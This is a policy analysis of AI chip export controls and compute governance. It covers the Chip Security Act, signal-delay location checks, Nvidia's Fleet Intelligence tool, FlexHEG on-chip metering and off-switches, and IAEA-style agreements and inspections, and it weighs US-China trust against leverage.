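The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that shows whether they have gone somewhere they shouldn't. A House committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and the bill is one of the three measures now attached to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so the deadline would be December 2027 if Congress passes the bill this month.

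The bill lets the department choose the mechanism, and it could accept on-site audits, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls only for "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors also visit at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound.

In a signal-based location check, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several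 years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but its Fleet Intelligence tool already does something similar, using server data and signal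 delays to estimate where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia introduced the tool as optional and has given no start date for making it compulsory for AI cloud companies abroad. The tool monitors more than 100,000 chips, about 2% of the number Nvidia is making this year.

For safety oversight, checks on customers are more useful than chip locations, which don't show a regulator who is using the chips. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to verify customers' identities and count the chip-hours they use, without reading their data or code. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time, so a cloud company could alert a regulator once a customer passed 35 million hours.

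Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible backdoors in its chips. In July 2026 China's embassy in Washington condemned all three bills and told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, Chow reported. Nvidia also objected when some American policymakers suggested remote kill switches in August 2025. It said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

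A location check reports where a chip is, while a kill switch stops it from working. A Chinese buyer may struggle to tell which one a chip has, since software that reports to an American company might also accept commands from it. Publishing the code helps, and Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence open source. But the Act is meant to keep chips out of China, so Beijing would have no reason to welcome it even if buyers could read all the code.

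Other countries might accept the checks if they got something in return. Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Rudometkin would gladly install the tool if it helped customers get chips approved, but feared that the November export rule could end up "vilifying an entire region". The checks are currently in addition to the licences that Malaysian and Singaporean buyers need. To keep those buyers, Washington could exempt chips with working checks from licensing, or promise a decision within weeks.

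American technology companies also worry about how the checks look to buyers. In September an industry group that includes Nvidia, Google and OpenAI urged Congress to drop the bill, saying it would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". These companies have an interest in fewer rules, but the distrust they describe does lead buyers to pay more for a local chip.

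### Rules built into the hardware

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would do much more than check a chip's location. It would place a second processor next to the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure, and route all the chip's instructions and data through it. The second processor could count operations, enforce agreed limits and produce signed records. A developer could then prove to a foreign regulator that a training run had stayed below a limit without handing over the model or its training data.

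The design's proponents are confident that some version is feasible, but it needs years of development. Ansari sorts 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table shows some of them.

| Mechanism | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Show how much compute each customer uses | Available now |
| Data-centre inspections | Let inspectors compare a site with its owner's declarations | Available now |
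| Location checks by signal delay | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | Counts the operations a chip performs | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Lets an inspector confirm how a developer trained a model | Needs research and development |
| Off-switch | Stops a chip when its licence expires | Needs research and development |
| Joint approval | Allows a large training run only if several parties sign | Speculative |

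The mechanisms that an arms-control-style treaty would need most are the least mature, though some of the components exist. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters are for debugging and were not designed to resist tampering by the chip's owner. The H100 can also prove what software it is running in a protected area, but that feature doesn't yet work across many chips at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

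Metering hardware would take up little space on the chip. One design adds 10,000 small security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If the leading companies started now, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China should be making much more of its own high-bandwidth memory, and its first commercial-scale immersion lithography machines could be close.

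FlexHEG could in principle cover Chinese chips, because it doesn't depend on Nvidia. Huawei could add the same kind of processor to its Ascend chips, but only Beijing could make it do so. Each country's inspectors would then have to trust a guarantee made in the other country. The proponents suggest open-source security designs that both sides could examine, though inspectors would still have to take sample chips apart to confirm that the factory had followed the design. Ansari adds that, as with nuclear safeguards, the seals don't have to be unbreakable as long as inspectors can detect tampering. Millions of older chips without the processor would still need ordinary inspections.

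A government that fears being cut off would probably accept chips that measure their own use long before it accepted chips that can be shut down remotely. Under one licensing scheme, a chip whose licence expired would run at 1% of its normal performance. If Washington issued the licences, it could cut off any buyer faster than an export ban could, because a ban leaves installed chips running.

The FlexHEG proposal would have governments share the decision by requiring all of them, or a majority, to approve licences. If all must approve, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If a majority is enough, the United States and its allies could outvote China. The risk is smaller if chips run by default and several independent governments must agree before anyone can turn them off. Ansari reports that people have suggested such an arrangement but that nobody has designed it in detail.

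### Sharing control over chips

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which offers countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology if they renounce the weapons and accept inspections. Under Belfield's agreement, countries could import advanced chips only if an international AI agency had certified their safety rules. The agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would also verify that countries follow those rules.

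Gomes also wants an international body like the IAEA, but would use it to make open models safer instead of limiting who gets them. Another proposal, the Global Compute Pause Button, is meant to let governments halt large training runs together. It combines a worldwide chip registry with limits on how many operations chips can perform, and it depends on hardware that doesn't exist yet.

All these plans would require the United States to give up some freedom of action. A certificate would do little for a country if Washington could still refuse it chips because it was a commercial or military rival. The AI Overwatch Act's ban, by contrast, would apply regardless of how China regulated its laboratories. Under these plans, China would have to open its data centres to inspectors and accept limits on its own chips as well as imported ones. It might agree if it jointly founded the agency, but it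 is unlikely to join as a customer that needs permission to buy.

To ease fears of a cut-off, the IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states that follow its safeguards but can't obtain reactor fuel on the market. A chip agency could hold a similar reserve of accelerators for countries that pass inspection. Unlike uranium, accelerators become outdated in a few years, so the agency would have to keep buying new ones or reserve time on working data centres.

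The five regional internet registries, which distribute the numerical addresses that networks use, offer a looser model. They are non-profits whose members, mostly network operators, pay fees and help set the rules. RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, has members in Russia and Iran, and in 2022 it refused a Ukrainian request to withdraw Russian networks' addresses. Data-centre operators in South-East Asia could run a similar registry for compute, which would list large clusters whether they used Nvidia or Huawei chips and write common rules for reporting training runs.

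But the registries issue the unique addresses that networks need to communicate. A compute registry would have no chips to issue, so an operator would gain little by joining unless the US government made it easier for members to get chips.

Russia and China tolerated ICANN partly because they could quickly replace the DNS root, a short public list, and because the United States had never used it to cut off a country. A chip regime can show similar restraint by publishing its rules, giving long notice before a cut-off and letting a country appeal, but chips would still be harder to replace. Washington has also used its control over chips many times, so a promise of restraint would need stronger backing than ICANN's did.

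### Oversight without shared hardware

Governments can also test models, report accidents and inspect data centres without using the same suppliers. From 1988 to 2001, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's missile sites, although neither country relied on the other for missiles. Each accepted inspections so that it could see what the other had.

Inspecting data centres would work similarly. Each government would declare its large sites, and inspectors would check the number of chips and the electricity use against the declaration. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, at 700 watts each, while BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, averaged only 150 kilowatts during training. Electricity use can therefore help confirm that a site is as large as declared, but on its own it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing,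 such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

To learn more about what a site is doing, inspectors would need training records. In one method, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used. An inspector can then repeat part of the training and check that the result matches. The two governments could do this on a computer cluster they both trust, which would limit how much each side's inspectors see of the other's secrets. Ordinary visits need no new technology, but the most demanding inspections, with short-notice access and continuous monitoring to detect deception, aren't yet feasible.

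Both sides would worry that inspections could be used for spying. A government that fears being cut off could still accept inspections more easily than chips with foreign controls, because withdrawing the inspectors wouldn't disable any hardware. But if Beijing refused the inspections, Washington couldn't respond by withholding chips from a laboratory that ran entirely on Chinese hardware.

The US-China incident channel is a smaller step. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments about setting it up, except that Washington's calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed at the same summit to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to the Associated Press (2026). Both could accept the channel because it needs no shared hardware and neither side can use it to cut the other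 off. But that also means neither side loses much by failing to report an accident.

Britain wants a wider agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes Andy Burnham's proposal for a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of leading economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham announced the proposal on 30 November 2026, warning that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction.

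The plan's advantages are that the G20 includes both the United States and China, and that joining the Compact would not make a country dependent on anyone's chips. It also shares several subjects with the planned US-China dialogue, which Bessent said would cover human oversight and testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

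G20 declarations aren't legally binding and need every member's agreement, and only weeks before Burnham spoke, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Members will most likely agree to a text that endorses independent checks but doesn't specify who carries them out. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain may have no system of its own to offer as a model.

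### Leverage, trust and the case for denial

These designs share a difficulty. A government that uses its hold over chips to slow a rival loses some of the trust it needs for a safety agreement, but a government with no hold over chips may have nothing to offer. A buyer deciding whether to accept safety conditions in return for foreign chips can be expected to agree when:

chance that the supply continues × advantage of the foreign chips > cost of the conditions

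Suppose that inspections and reporting would cost a country $40 million in lost secrecy and extra work. The figures are invented.

| Advantage over local chips | Chance that supply continues | Expected benefit | Does the country accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 80% | $80 million | Yes |
| $100 million | 30% | $30 million | No |
| $50 million | 90% | $45 million | Yes, narrowly |
| $30 million | 100% | $30 million | No |

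In the second row, the supplier has excellent chips but the buyer doesn't trust it. In the last row, the buyer trusts the supplier completely but has a good enough local alternative. A supplier that becomes trustworthy only after its rival has caught up will therefore be too late to keep the buyer.

For China, both numbers on the left-hand side of the formula matter now: the chance of continued supply and the advantage of American chips. Washington's reversals on the H20 give Beijing good reason to rate the first low. The second is still very large for training but should shrink in some layers of the stack as Chinese memory production grows towards 2028. If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law this month, its 18-month ban will last until at least mid-2028, through much of the period when an offer of Blackwell chips would be most valuable. An agreement in that period would have to rely on inspections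 and cloud records, because the more ambitious verification hardware won't be ready.

Those who favour strict denial doubt that a good bargain is available. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer accused Trump in September of having "negotiated away our export controls", and Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress should set export policy instead of leaving it to talks with China, Roll Call reported. They and other supporters of tight controls can point out that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, so American restraint in using them would not necessarily keep it using American technology. Beijing's response to the H200 offer supports this argument. The argument is weaker for countries such as Malaysia, which have no comparable programme and would mostly be content to keep buying American chips.

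Another argument for denial is that a buyer can accept inspectors until it has the chips and then expel them. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month. A supplier can stop future deliveries after a breach, but it can't take back chips already installed. Defenders of denial would rather keep a lead they are sure of than give up part of it for promises that nobody can yet verify well.

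Renting chips through the cloud meets part of that objection, because the cloud company keeps the chips and can end the service after a breach. Under the November rule, officials could already license large Chinese tenants on condition that they report major training runs and share safety test results. A Chinese laboratory would be wary, because renting is safest for the supplier but also the easiest arrangement to cut off. Washington could reduce that risk by promising a fixed notice period, such as six months, before ending a licence for any reason except a breach of the safety terms. The laboratory would have time to finish a training run, and officials would learn far more about its work than if it used Huawei chips at home.
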